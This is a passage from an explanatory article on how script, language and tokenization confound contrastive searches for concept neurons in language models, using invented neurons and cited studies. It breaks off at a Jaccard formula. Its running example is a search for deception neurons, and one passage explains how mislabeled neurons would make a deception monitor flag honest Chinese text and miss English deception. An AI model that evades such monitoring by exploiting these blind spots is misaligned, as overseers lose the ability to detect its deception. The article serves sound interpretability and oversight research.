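# Script and language confounds in contrastive analysis of language model neurons, and controls for them

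## How researchers find concept neurons by comparing two sets of texts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and predicts which token comes next. To make each prediction, the network computes many intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their oldest methods is to look for *concept neurons*, which are single units inside the network whose output changes when a text contains some concept, such as football, deception or a personality trait. To find them, researchers usually run the model on one group of texts with the concept and another without it, then pick the units whose outputs differ most between the groups.

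The comparison works only if the two sets of texts are alike except for the concept, which is hard to guarantee. Texts from different places may be in different languages or writing systems. Researchers can then mistake a neuron that responds to Chinese characters, for example, for one that responds to the concept. Understanding this error requires knowing what a neuron computes, how researchers score it, and what input a model receives when the same sentence is written in another script.

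### What a neuron computes and where researchers read it

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which works on one position at a time. The MLP block receives a vector $\mathbf{x}$, the model's running representation of the text at that position. Neuron $j$ multiplies this vector by its own learned weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $\phi$:

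$$a_j = \phi(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

The result $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. A second set of weights then mixes the activations of all the neurons in the layer into the block's output. (Many recent models also multiply $a_j$ by another weighted sum of $\mathbf{x}$ before the mixing step.) Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, counted about 352,000 such neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version.

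A sentence of twenty tokens yields twenty activations per neuron, and researchers differ in which they use. Many use the activation at the last token, because each position in these models draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last can draw on the whole text. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for personality traits. For programming concepts, *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) uses the activation at the first token of the concept itself, such as the word *for* that opens a loop in Python code. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) takes each unit's highest activation anywhere in the sentence. Researchers studying language-specific neurons tend to average activations over every token of a corpus, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025).

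Reading neuron activations at the last token can affect comparisons across languages. An English sentence usually ends in a full stop (.) and a Chinese one in a small circle (。), so the comparison uses two different tokens even when the sentences have the same meaning.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers have moved to *SAE features*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature with its own activation. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how the model makes verbs agree with subjects, a result comparable to that of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP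 block's output, after the mixing step, where the set of units needed is about a hundred times larger. Researchers contrast two groups of texts in the same way whether they use neurons or SAE features, and they can make the same mistakes with either.

### The recipe

Wilam divides any such reading into the *stimuli*, meaning the inputs, and the *arithmetic* that turns activations into one statement per neuron. In practice the procedure runs as follows:

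1. Collect a contrast set: one group of inputs with the target concept and one group without it.
2. Run the model on every input and record each neuron's activation at the chosen position or positions.
3. Compute for each neuron a score that measures how far its activations separate the two groups.
4. Rank the neurons and keep those at the top, by a fixed number, a percentage or a threshold.
5. Intervene, in the more careful studies: set the chosen neurons to zero, or push them up, and observe what the model then does differently.

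Most of the technical literature concerns steps 3 and 4, although step 1 has more influence on the result. For step 1, researchers either write a handful of templates by hand or sample real text from a corpus, and Wilam objects to both. A template fixes everything around the concept without anyone stating that choice, so the result may hold only for that template. In a corpus sample, length, vocabulary and surrounding material all vary, and may vary differently in the two groups. Wilam's control for the Python loop keeps the word *for* but puts it inside a comment or a string, where it doesn't start a loop. Subtracting a neuron's response to the control then removes its response to the word alone.

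### Three scores

The simplest score is the *mean difference*, a neuron's average activation on the $N^+$ concept inputs minus its average on the $N^-$ control inputs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i=1}^{N^+} a_j(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{N^-}\sum_{i=1}^{N^-} a_j(x_i^-)$$

A positive value means that the neuron is more active on the concept texts, a negative value that it is less active. The raw number is hard to compare across neurons, since one may vary by tenths and another by tens. Researchers therefore often divide it by the pooled standard deviation $s_j$ of the two groups, which gives Cohen's $d$:

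$$d_j = \Delta_j / s_j$$

Zheng and colleagues keep a neuron if $|d_j|$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.8 and its raw mean difference is also among the largest in the model. With 1,000 pairs of texts per trait, that leaves about 0.5% of neurons. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which contrasts original prose with AI-written prose, adds Welch's $t$, where the same difference stands over its standard error:

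$$t_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{\sqrt{s_{+,j}^2/N^+ + s_{-,j}^2/N^-}}$$

Here $s_{+,j}$ and $s_{-,j}$ are the neuron's standard deviations within each group. As the number of texts grows, $d$ stabilizes while $t$ keeps growing, so a large enough sample makes even a slight difference highly significant. Statistical significance is evidence that the neuron responds differently to the two groups, but not of which difference between them it responds to.

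*Average precision* comes from the "expert unit" tradition that Suau and colleagues began. They treat each unit as a ready-made classifier. Sort all the sentences by the unit's activation, highest first, and go down the list; at every concept sentence, note what share of the sentences so far contain the concept; then average those shares. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{AP}_j = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{sentence } k \text{ has the concept}} P_j(k)$$

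where $P_j(k)$ is the share of concept sentences among the top $k$. Suppose two of five sentences contain the concept and a unit ranks them first and third. The shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. Unlike the mean difference, the score looks in one direction only: a neuron that reliably falls silent on the concept ends up near the bottom.

Suau and colleagues built 1,641 concepts from sentences in which a keyword has a known dictionary sense. For 1,344 of them, the control sentences lack the keyword. For the other 297, the control sentences use the same word in another sense, such as *note* meaning a reminder and *note* in music. In RoBERTa-large, nearly every concept in the first group had a unit with an average precision above 0.90, while scores in the second group varied widely and many fell below that. This is probably because a unit can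 separate *football* sentences from the rest by responding to the word "football", without representing the concept. It can't do this when both sets contain the word, so far fewer units qualify.

*Language Activation Probability Entropy*, or LAPE, serves a narrower purpose. Tang and colleagues introduced it to find neurons specific to one or two languages, and it compares several languages at once where the other scores compare two groups. For neuron $j$ and language $k$, let $p_j^k$ be the share of tokens in that language on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each share by their sum gives values $p_j'^k$ that add up to 1, and LAPE is the entropy of those values:

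$$\mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k p_j'^k \log p_j'^k$$

Entropy is low when one value dominates and high when the values are even. Take two invented neurons and three languages:

| | English | Chinese | Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, share of tokens above zero | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.04 | |
| Neuron A, after dividing by 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Neuron B, share of tokens above zero | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
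| Neuron B, after dividing by 1.60 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.08 |

For neuron A the three terms are 0.05 × 3.00, 0.90 × 0.105 and 0.05 × 3.00, which sum to 0.39 in natural logarithms. Neuron B is close to the three-language maximum of log 3, about 1.10. Neuron A is therefore the candidate for a Chinese neuron. But a neuron that fired a tenth as often in every language would also get 0.39, so Tang and colleagues add a floor on activation share. They take the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and keep only those whose activation share in at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all such shares. In the largest LLaMA-2 model that floor was 0.515, which neuron A would exceed.

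Setting a language's selected neurons to zero damaged the model's handling of that language far more than its handling of most others. Chinese and Japanese, which shared about a quarter of their selected neurons, were an exception. Zeroing one language's neurons also hurt the other, and Tang and colleagues suggest this is probably because the two languages share characters. If so, some of the neurons that LAPE labels as Chinese or Japanese respond to characters and not to either language.

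Later work has found other weaknesses in LAPE. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, point out that the score depends on which languages the researcher compares, and that a cut at zero discards any information in negative activations. LAPE also treats a neuron as evenly spread across languages if its activation is above zero in all of them, even if it is much higher in one. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows neurons that LAPE misses for this reason. Researchers still use LAPE for both neurons and SAE features, for example in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which concludes that such units respond more to script than to linguistic structure.

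### The localizer, from brain imaging

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brains earlier. The areas that process language lie in slightly different places in different people, so anatomy is a poor guide to where they are. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2010) used a *localizer*, a short task done in the scanner that contrasts a target condition with a control condition. Participants read sentences and then lists of pronounceable non-words, and the language network is defined as the areas that respond more to the sentences. Matching the control perceptually matters a lot. Because non-words are also made of letters, the subtraction removes the response to seeing letters, which a blank-screen control would have left in.

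AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the procedure to language models almost unchanged. They presented 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, computed Welch's $t$ for every unit and kept the units with the highest values. Their units are the coordinates of each layer's output (131,072 in LLaMA-3-8B, for example) rather than MLP neurons, but the logic is the same. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, matched the two sets more closely by using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. They compared the absolute values of activations. Both groups also tested their units by ablating them (switching them off).

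### A recent case: personality concepts

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used this method in full. Their texts are the sixty short statements of the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire. Each statement belongs to one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. For each trait, the statements for that trait form the concept group and the statements for the other four form the control. The same English instruction precedes every statement and asks the model to name the trait.

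The researchers recorded each MLP neuron's value at the last token, just before the nonlinear function, and used average precision to score how well it picked out each trait's statements. A neuron that ranked the statements at random would score about 0.2, since a fifth of them belong to each trait. In Llama 3 8B, the top 1,000 neurons per trait clustered in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, with little overlap between traits. The researchers then set the 30% most selective neurons for a target trait to very high values, and those for the true trait to very low ones. A simple classifier that predicts the trait from the model's internal state switched to the target in more than 80% of cases for some traits. The model's own answers changed much less, by roughly half at best, and often towards a trait other than the target.

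Script and language do not confound this contrast, because all the statements come from one inventory and appear in one prompt. Vocabulary could, because statements about extraversion share words about talking and company. A neuron that responds to those words would score as well as one that responds to extraversion as psychologists define it. The interventions cannot distinguish the two, since increasing the activation of a "talkative" neuron would also make the label "extraversion" more likely.

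### Language, script, characters and tokens

Four properties of a text are easy to confuse. Its *language* is its vocabulary and grammar, such as those of English, Serbian or Hindi. Its *script* is its writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic, Devanagari or Chinese characters. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic in daily life, so a text's script can change while its language stays the same. Its *character set* is the set of characters that occur in it, including digits, punctuation and accented letters. French and English share a script, but French has é and ç. Its *tokenization* is how a particular model's tokenizer splits it into tokens, and is the only one of the four properties that depends on the model.

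A neuron receives vectors that begin as tokens, so a change of script affects it through the tokenizer. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge the pairs that occur most often in a training corpus until common words become single tokens. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) explains that a plain Latin letter takes one byte in the standard encoding and a Cyrillic letter takes two. The Serbian sentence *Pas spava* ("the dog is sleeping") takes nine bytes, including the space. The same sentence in Cyrillic, *Пас спава*, takes seventeen, and its letters have no bytes in common with the Latin ones.

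The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer's merges. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) ran matched Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic script through the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models. The two versions shared no tokens, though their token counts differed by only one or two on average.

Other scripts show wider gaps, and the Latin version does not always need fewer tokens. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares South Asian texts in their native scripts with the same texts in Latin letters. On cl100k_base, an older OpenAI tokenizer, the Latin version needs only 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens. On Sarvam-1, whose tokenizer focuses on Indian languages, it needs 1.55 to 1.86 times as many for nine of them. Ukrainian also needs 2 to 19% more tokens in Latin letters than in Cyrillic on most of the current tokenizers that Dobrovolskyi tested. Across five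 languages, the script that needed fewer tokens was the one that dominates the web for that language.

*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) traces a rate of about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word to a single splitting rule inherited from GPT-2, which recognises only characters that the Unicode standard classes as letters. In Devanagari, most vowels after a consonant are written as marks, so the rule splits words at every vowel sign. Adding more Nepali training text did not fix the splits.

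### When the groups differ in more than the concept

A *confound* is a property other than the concept that differs systematically between the two groups of a contrast set. For example, if the concept texts are long and the control texts are short, length inflates the score of every neuron that responds to it. If half the texts in each group are long and half are short, length adds noise but favours neither group.

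Suppose a researcher looks for deception neurons by comparing deceptive passages, mostly from Chinese sources, with ordinary English passages. Besides deception, the two groups differ in language, script, character set, punctuation and number of tokens. Neuron A from the table above, which fires on 72% of Chinese tokens and 4% of English ones, would rank near the top of the list even though it has no connection to deception. It would be an *apparent concept neuron*, meaning one that is selected for a concept but responds to something else. New texts from the same two sources would seem to confirm the finding, because they would differ in the same ways. None of the scores corrects for this, because each takes the division into groups as given. The next section shows how large the error gets.

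Real models have many neurons that such a contrast could pick up. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found strongly Chinese-selective neurons using only 44 English sentences and their Chinese translations. Switching off the top ones in Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's surprisal, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, by 10.7 nats per token on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one.

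A wrong label can cause errors in both monitoring and editing. A monitor that watches the supposed deception neurons would flag honest Chinese text and miss deception in English. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) describes the related case of a feature that does detect deception, but mainly in English, so it could miss the same content in Serbian Cyrillic. Editing is riskier still, because suppressing these neurons to make a model more honest would mostly damage its Chinese. Research on personality editing gives some idea of the damage caused by altering neurons that also serve other functions. Zheng and colleagues re-examined an earlier method that changed about 20,000 neurons per trait. The edited model's accuracy on school mathematics problems, originally 75%, fell by 5 to 66 percentage points.

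## How a difference in script produces an apparent concept neuron

Simple arithmetic shows how far a difference in script can distort a neuron's score. Suppose that every text in an experiment either has the target concept or lacks it, and that every text is in one of two scripts. Let $C$ be 1 for a text with the concept and 0 for a text without it. Let $S$ be 1 for a text in Chinese characters and 0 for a text in Latin letters. The neuron's expected activation, meaning its average over very many texts of the same kind, is then

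$$E[a] = b_0 + b_c\,C + b_s\,S + b_{cs}\,C\,S$$

Here $b_0$ is the neuron's activation on Latin-script text without the concept. The concept adds $b_c$, and the change of script adds $b_s$. The *interaction*, $b_{cs}$, is the further change in activation when a text has the concept and is in Chinese characters. A neuron whose activation rises with deception in English, but rises much less in Chinese, would have a positive $b_c$ and a negative $b_{cs}$.

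The formula requires no assumption about how neurons behave. Two yes-or-no properties give four kinds of text, each with its own average, and four coefficients can reproduce any four averages exactly. Setting $b_{cs}$ to zero, as some of the examples below do, adds an assumption.

It matters what $S$ stands for, because in most real contrast sets the texts in Chinese characters are also in the Chinese language and use Chinese punctuation. In that case $b_s$ includes the neuron's response to all three together, and separating them requires texts that keep the language and change the script.

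### Four contrasts

The four averages are:

| | Latin letters | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Without the concept | $b_0$ | $b_0 + b_s$ |
| With the concept | $b_0 + b_c$ | $b_0 + b_c + b_s + b_{cs}$ |

A mean difference subtracts one of these cells from another, and $b_0$ always cancels. Four such subtractions compare texts with the concept to texts without it:

| Contrast | Concept texts | Control texts | Expected mean difference |
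|---|---|---|---|
| Fully confounded | Chinese characters | Latin letters | $b_c + b_s + b_{cs}$ |
| Matched in Latin letters | Latin letters | Latin letters | $b_c$ |
| Matched in Chinese characters | Chinese characters | Chinese characters | $b_c + b_{cs}$ |
| Reversed | Latin letters | Chinese characters | $b_c - b_s$ |

A search for deception neurons that compares deceptive Chinese passages with ordinary English ones fully confounds deception with script. This gives one number for three unknown effects. If the mean difference is 2, the neuron may respond only to deception ($b_c = 2$), only to Chinese text ($b_s = 2$), or only to deception in Chinese ($b_{cs} = 2$). No statistic can distinguish these cases, because the data contain no ordinary Chinese text or deceptive English text.

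Adding the missing texts solves the problem, even if the researcher adds them as a second confounded contrast. The fully confounded and reversed contrasts sum to $2b_c + b_{cs}$, as do the two matched contrasts, and half of this sum is the concept's average effect across the two scripts. Subtracting the reversed contrast from the confounded one gives $2b_s + b_{cs}$, which is twice the average effect of script. So a researcher with deceptive Chinese and honest English texts needs honest Chinese and deceptive English ones, and more texts of the original two kinds won't solve the problem.

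### Three invented neurons

The next table puts three neurons through all four contrasts. The numbers are invented for illustration, and none of the neurons has an interaction.

| Neuron | $b_c$ | $b_s$ | Fully confounded | Matched in Latin | Matched in Chinese | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure script | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Pure concept | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
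| Mixed | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The fully confounded contrast ranks the mixed neuron first, the script neuron second and the concept neuron last. A researcher who kept the top two would discard the one neuron that responds only to the concept. Either matched contrast ranks the concept neuron first and gives the script neuron a score of zero.

The reversed contrast is harder to interpret. Ranking neurons by signed mean difference puts the concept neuron first, but ranking by absolute value, as Zheng and colleagues do, puts the script neuron first with a score of 2. The mixed neuron also changes sign between the confounded and reversed contrasts, even though the concept raises its activation. This happens whenever $b_s$ is larger than a positive $b_c$, so a check that requires the same sign in every contrast can reject neurons with a real concept effect (a later section covers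 how often such checks are wrong).

A confound can also hide a neuron that responds to the concept. A fourth invented neuron, with $b_c = 1$ and $b_s = -1$, becomes more active on the concept and less active on Chinese text. Its expected mean difference in the fully confounded contrast is zero, so it would not make the list.

Cohen's $d$ and average precision don't separate script from concept either. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between the group averages by the spread within the groups, and when each group is entirely in one script, the script difference adds nothing to that spread. A script neuron whose averages differ by 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, would get a $d$ of 2, far above a threshold of 0.8. Average precision is 1, the maximum, for any neuron that activates more on every Chinese text than on any Latin-script text.

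### When only some texts are in the other script

Few researchers would knowingly compare an all-Chinese group with an all-English one. It is easier to miss a small imbalance, for instance when a corpus search for the concept brings in some foreign-language pages and the search for controls does not. Let $p$ be the share of concept texts in Chinese characters and $q$ the share of control texts. The two group averages are then

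$$\text{concept: } b_0 + b_c + p\,(b_s + b_{cs}) \qquad \text{control: } b_0 + q\,b_s$$

and their difference is

$$E[\Delta] = b_c + (p - q)\,b_s + p\,b_{cs}$$

All four contrasts are special cases. For example, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ gives the fully confounded one, and $p = 0$ and $q = 1$ the reversed one. Without an interaction, the bias is

$$\text{bias} = (p - q)\,b_s$$

Suppose 10% of the concept texts are in Chinese characters, none of the controls are, and the neuron has a $b_s$ of 5. The bias is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so a neuron that does not respond to the concept gets a score equal to the mixed neuron's real concept effect. With a $b_s$ of 8, its score would be 0.8, the same as the pure concept neuron's.

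The bias depends on the difference between the two groups' shares of Chinese text, not on the total amount. If 40% of each group is in Chinese characters, the script effect cancels. The interaction still contributes $p\,b_{cs}$, so the score is a weighted average of the concept's effects in the two scripts. Researchers can reasonably report this average as long as they state the mix of scripts.

Cohen's $d$ can help exclude the neuron here, though not under full confounding. If the neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 1 within each script, mixing scripts raises the variance of the concept group to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 3.25. The pooled standard deviation becomes 1.46, and $d$ is 0.5 / 1.46 = 0.34, so a fixed threshold of 0.8 would exclude the neuron. With groups of equal size, the neuron's average precision would be about 0.60, compared with about 0.50 for a random ranking.

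The meaning of the share $p$ depends on how researchers combine activations across a text. If they average over every token, $p$ is a share of tokens, and one Chinese name in a long English article barely changes it. If they take the highest activation in the text, that one name is enough to produce the neuron's full response, and $p$ becomes the share of texts containing any Chinese character. A set of English news stories about China could then be heavily confounded even if it looks entirely English to someone skimming it.

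Wilam measured a similar imbalance in Python code, where the confound was neighbouring statements rather than script. The design required the share of each neighbouring construct to differ by at most 0.15 between concept and control prompts. But for eight compound statements, such as *for*, *if* and *with*, the largest difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.68.

For two of the eight, *with* and *for*, Wilam could re-weight the control prompts to remove the difference. Re-weighting moved the reading for *with* 5.5 times as far as redrawing the surrounding code did. It also changed the list of neurons. The original and re-weighted lists overlapped by 0.77, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for two fresh draws under the same weighting. For *for*, re-weighting moved the reading about three times as far as a fresh draw did, but any change in the list was within noise. An imbalance can therefore shift the scores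 noticeably without detectably changing the list, so whether the list changes has to be measured in each case.

### Keeping only the top of the list

Most searches end by keeping a fixed number or percentage of neurons, which makes the bias worse. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in all, so keeping the top 0.1% selects about 459. A bias that affected 300 neurons would barely change an average over the whole model, since they are less than 0.07% of its neurons, but they would make up about 65% of the selected neurons if all 300 ranked in the top 0.1%.

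A fixed-length list such as "the top 459" also always contains 459 neurons, even when none respond to the concept, whereas a threshold can return an empty list. Each script neuron on the fixed-length list takes a place that a concept neuron might have had.

Real models seem to have enough language-specific neurons to fill the list. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) counted these neurons in Llama-3.1 across 21 languages. At the strictest setting, it found 681 for Chinese, 638 for Japanese and 400 for Arabic, compared with 298 for Spanish and 269 for French. The Chinese neurons alone outnumber the places on the list. Script probably doesn't fully explain the higher counts, since Maltese, which uses Latin letters, had 617.

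These counts measure how many neurons fire mainly for one language, not how many have a large mean difference between languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* comes closer to measuring that difference, because it selects neurons whose activation values overlap little between languages. In a list of 459 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, it found 232 that distinguish Chinese and Japanese from five languages written in Latin letters. Some of the 232 may be less active on Chinese than on the other languages, and these would reach the top of a ranking by mean difference only if the researcher used absolute values.

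### Why more data does not help

Collecting more texts, the usual remedy for an unreliable result, makes the list worse here, as a larger invented example can show. Suppose no neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to the concept. Exactly 300 neurons respond to script, each with a $b_s$ of 5, and every neuron's activation otherwise varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Ten percent of the concept texts are in Chinese characters and none of the controls are. The researcher keeps the 459 neurons with the highest mean difference.

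| Texts in each group | Standard deviation of the noise in a mean difference | Script neurons among the top 459 | Welch's $t$ of a typical script neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | about 185 (40%) | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 300 (65%) | 24 |

With 100 texts in each group, chance gives several hundred ordinary neurons a mean difference near 0.5, and some of them displace about 115 script neurons from the selection. With 10,000 texts in each group, the chance differences shrink to a tenth of their former size. The larger sample doesn't reduce the bias of 0.5, so every script neuron is selected.

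Small p-values are also misleading, because a script neuron's average activation really does differ between the two groups. A strict correction for testing 458,752 neurons requires a $t$ of about 5.3. The typical script neuron falls below this threshold with 100 texts but easily exceeds it with 10,000.

Shuffling the labels is also a common safeguard. The researcher assigns texts to the concept and control groups at random, recomputes the scores, and checks that the real scores are higher. But shuffling spreads the Chinese texts evenly over both groups, so it removes the script difference along with the concept difference. The real scores will exceed the shuffled ones whether the concept or the script produced them. In Wilam's experiment, the imbalanced *with* prompts passed this check with an overall response 7.2 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

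Picking the highest scorers from hundreds of thousands of neurons selects many that scored high by chance. Testing them on held-out texts, which played no part in the selection, does correct for this. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that the selectivity of single concept neurons, in units of their own spread, fell from about 6 on the texts used to select them to about 2 on held-out texts. Several concepts then scored below the made-up concepts used as a baseline.

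Differences due to chance rarely recur on new texts, but $(p - q)\,b_s$ remains as long as the new texts have the same imbalance. In the invented example with 100 texts, the list contains about 185 script neurons and 274 that passed by chance. If the researcher draws another 100 texts for each group in the same way and keeps only neurons whose mean difference is again above 0.3, about 170 script neurons and five chance ones would remain. The check would raise the share of script neurons on the list from 40% to 97%.

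Held-out texts can expose the confound only if their proportions of each script differ from those in the original set. If both new groups had the same proportions, the difference in the script neurons' mean activation between the groups would fall to about zero.

### The last token

Reading activations at the last token creates another confound. The model's vector at each position starts as the embedding of the token there, a fixed list of numbers that the model looks up. Chinese and English full stops are different tokens, so if the texts end in full stops, the Chinese and English groups differ in this starting vector before the model has processed any of the preceding text. A neuron that responds only to the Chinese full stop would separate the two groups perfectly.

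One can split the script effect at the last token into two parts:

$$b_s = b_{\text{token}} + b_{\text{context}}$$

The first part comes from the final token itself, and the second from what the attention layers bring in from earlier in the text. If every text in both groups ends in the same token, $b_{\text{token}}$ is zero, but the rest of the script effect remains.

Wilam's Python experiments give an idea of how much the token alone can matter. In the model's vocabulary, an indented *for* and an unindented *for* are separate tokens, and their embeddings are no more alike than those of two random tokens. Both express the same concept, the start of a loop, yet their lists of top neurons overlapped by only 0.49, compared with about 0.84 for lists from fresh draws of the same kind of prompt. Across twelve Python constructs, the overlap between indented and unindented versions ranged from 0.44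 to 0.71. Some of the difference may come from the different surroundings of indented and unindented code. The effect of a full stop in another script could be larger or smaller, since Wilam's prompts were all Python code.

Wilam kept a construct only if at least 80% of the concept prompts and of the control prompts had the same token at the position where the experiment read the activations. This rule excluded 19 of the 188 constructs. Someone comparing texts in two languages could satisfy the same rule by ending every text with the same token, such as a line break.

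That would still leave $b_{\text{context}}$, and there is good evidence that script information reaches the last position through attention. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same Hindi prompts in Devanagari and in Latin letters. They then took the outputs of five attention heads, the units that move information between positions, from the Devanagari run and copied them into the Latin one. When they did this at every step of generation, the model wrote its answer in Devanagari every time.

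Averaging over all tokens would reduce the effect of the final full stop, but it wouldn't remove the confound, because nearly every other token in a Chinese text also indicates the script.

### What a push from English towards Mandarin shows

The severity of this confound depends on how large $b_s$ is in real models. Some indirect evidence comes from experiments that compute a mean difference over the model's whole internal state. The researcher runs the model on English prompts and their Mandarin translations, averages the internal vectors of each set at an early layer, and subtracts the English average from the Mandarin one to get a direction from English towards Mandarin. The researcher then rotates the vector for another prompt a few degrees in that direction, without changing its length, and measures how far the vectors near the end of the model move.

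Most small pushes of this sort hardly change the later layers until the angle reaches a certain size, and then those layers change quickly. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, a push from English towards Mandarin took effect at much smaller angles than a push in a random direction or along an SAE feature. But pushes from male to female and from Python to Haskell code gave similar results, so there is no sign that the English-to-Mandarin push is stronger than a push along an ordinary concept.

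Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, extended the work to six models and 33 directions. Ten lead from English to other languages, including Chinese, nine lead to programming languages, and fourteen are for concepts such as honesty, wealth and sentiment. They asked whether a model is more sensitive to a direction than to mixtures of it with another. They scaled each direction by the push it needs on its own, and fitted the pushes $x$ and $y$ that together just take effect to the curve

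$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

If $p$ is 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture takes effect at the same total push as either direction alone. If $p$ is higher, mixtures need a harder push. The median $p$ was 2.02 for random directions and 2.30 for pairs of the 33 directions. At 2.30, an equal mixture needs a push about 5% larger than either direction alone. This suggests that the model treats these directions as meaningful, though the effect is modest.

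Sensitivity also varied between single directions, by a factor of up to about 70 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the change in the model's predictions. Because the range is so wide, researchers can infer little from a comparison with random directions about how a language direction would compare with the particular concept they are studying.

A small shift from English towards Mandarin at an early layer spreads to later layers, where neurons could respond to it, so large values of $b_s$ are plausible. But the experiments don't measure $b_s$, which is how much a neuron changes when real text changes script. They set every direction to the same length and shift the model's state by a chosen amount. They also report a single distance for the model's whole state, which could reflect a few neurons that change a lot or many that change a little.

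A contrast also picks out a neuron that fires strongly on Chinese text even if the neuron has no effect on what the model does. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ranking neurons by how strongly they fire for a language gave different results from ranking them by their effect on the model's predictions.

Translation changes the language as well as the script, and the ten language directions of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can't separate the two. Six lead to languages that use Latin letters, as English does. The other four, including the one towards Chinese, change both language and script.

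Gurgurov and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the difference between two scripts of the same language. They used 900 sentences each in Hindi and Arabic, in the native script and in Latin letters. Adding the resulting direction at every layer switched the script of the model's answers and mostly preserved their meaning. A direction towards Latin letters built from those two languages also worked on most of the other scripts they tried, such as Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. At least part of the model's response therefore depends on script rather than language.

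They too scaled their directions to a standard length, so finding the size of $b_s$ for single neurons requires recording the neurons while the script changes. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* did this and found that romanization shifts the behaviour of individual neurons while the average activation over many neurons stays about the same, as expected if $b_s$ is positive for some neurons and negative for others. A researcher therefore can't rule out a script confound by checking that the two groups produce the same average activation.

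## Experiments that change the script and keep the language

Romanization changes a text's script but is meant to keep its words and grammar. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues romanized nine languages and checked whether LAPE, an entropy score used to find language-specific neurons, still picked the same neurons for each. If the neurons it picks for Hindi respond to the language rather than its script, it should pick nearly the same ones when the Hindi is written in Latin letters.

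Most of each list changed. This is good evidence that script strongly affects these neurons, although parts of the experimental design probably make the change look larger than it is.

### The same sentences in three written forms

The texts came from FLORES+, a set of about a thousand sentences that professional translators have put into many languages. The nine romanized languages were Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. English and Spanish, which already use Latin letters, served as comparisons.

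Verma and colleagues romanized the texts with the transliterator in ICU, a widely used software library. The transliterator converts scripts by fixed rules, turning Russian *Москва* into *Moskva*, for example. They made one version with diacritics, such as the bar over a long vowel, and one without. They then ran the whole search separately on the native scripts and on each romanized version.

For neurons, they used the thresholds Tang and colleagues introduced with LAPE. For SAE features, they required a feature to be active in at least 98% of a language's sentences and on at least 10% of its tokens. They then assigned the feature to every language in which its activation share was at least 80% of its highest share. The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and the most detailed results are for the smallest.

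### How much the lists overlap

The measure of overlap is the *Jaccard similarity* of two lists $A$ and $B$, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

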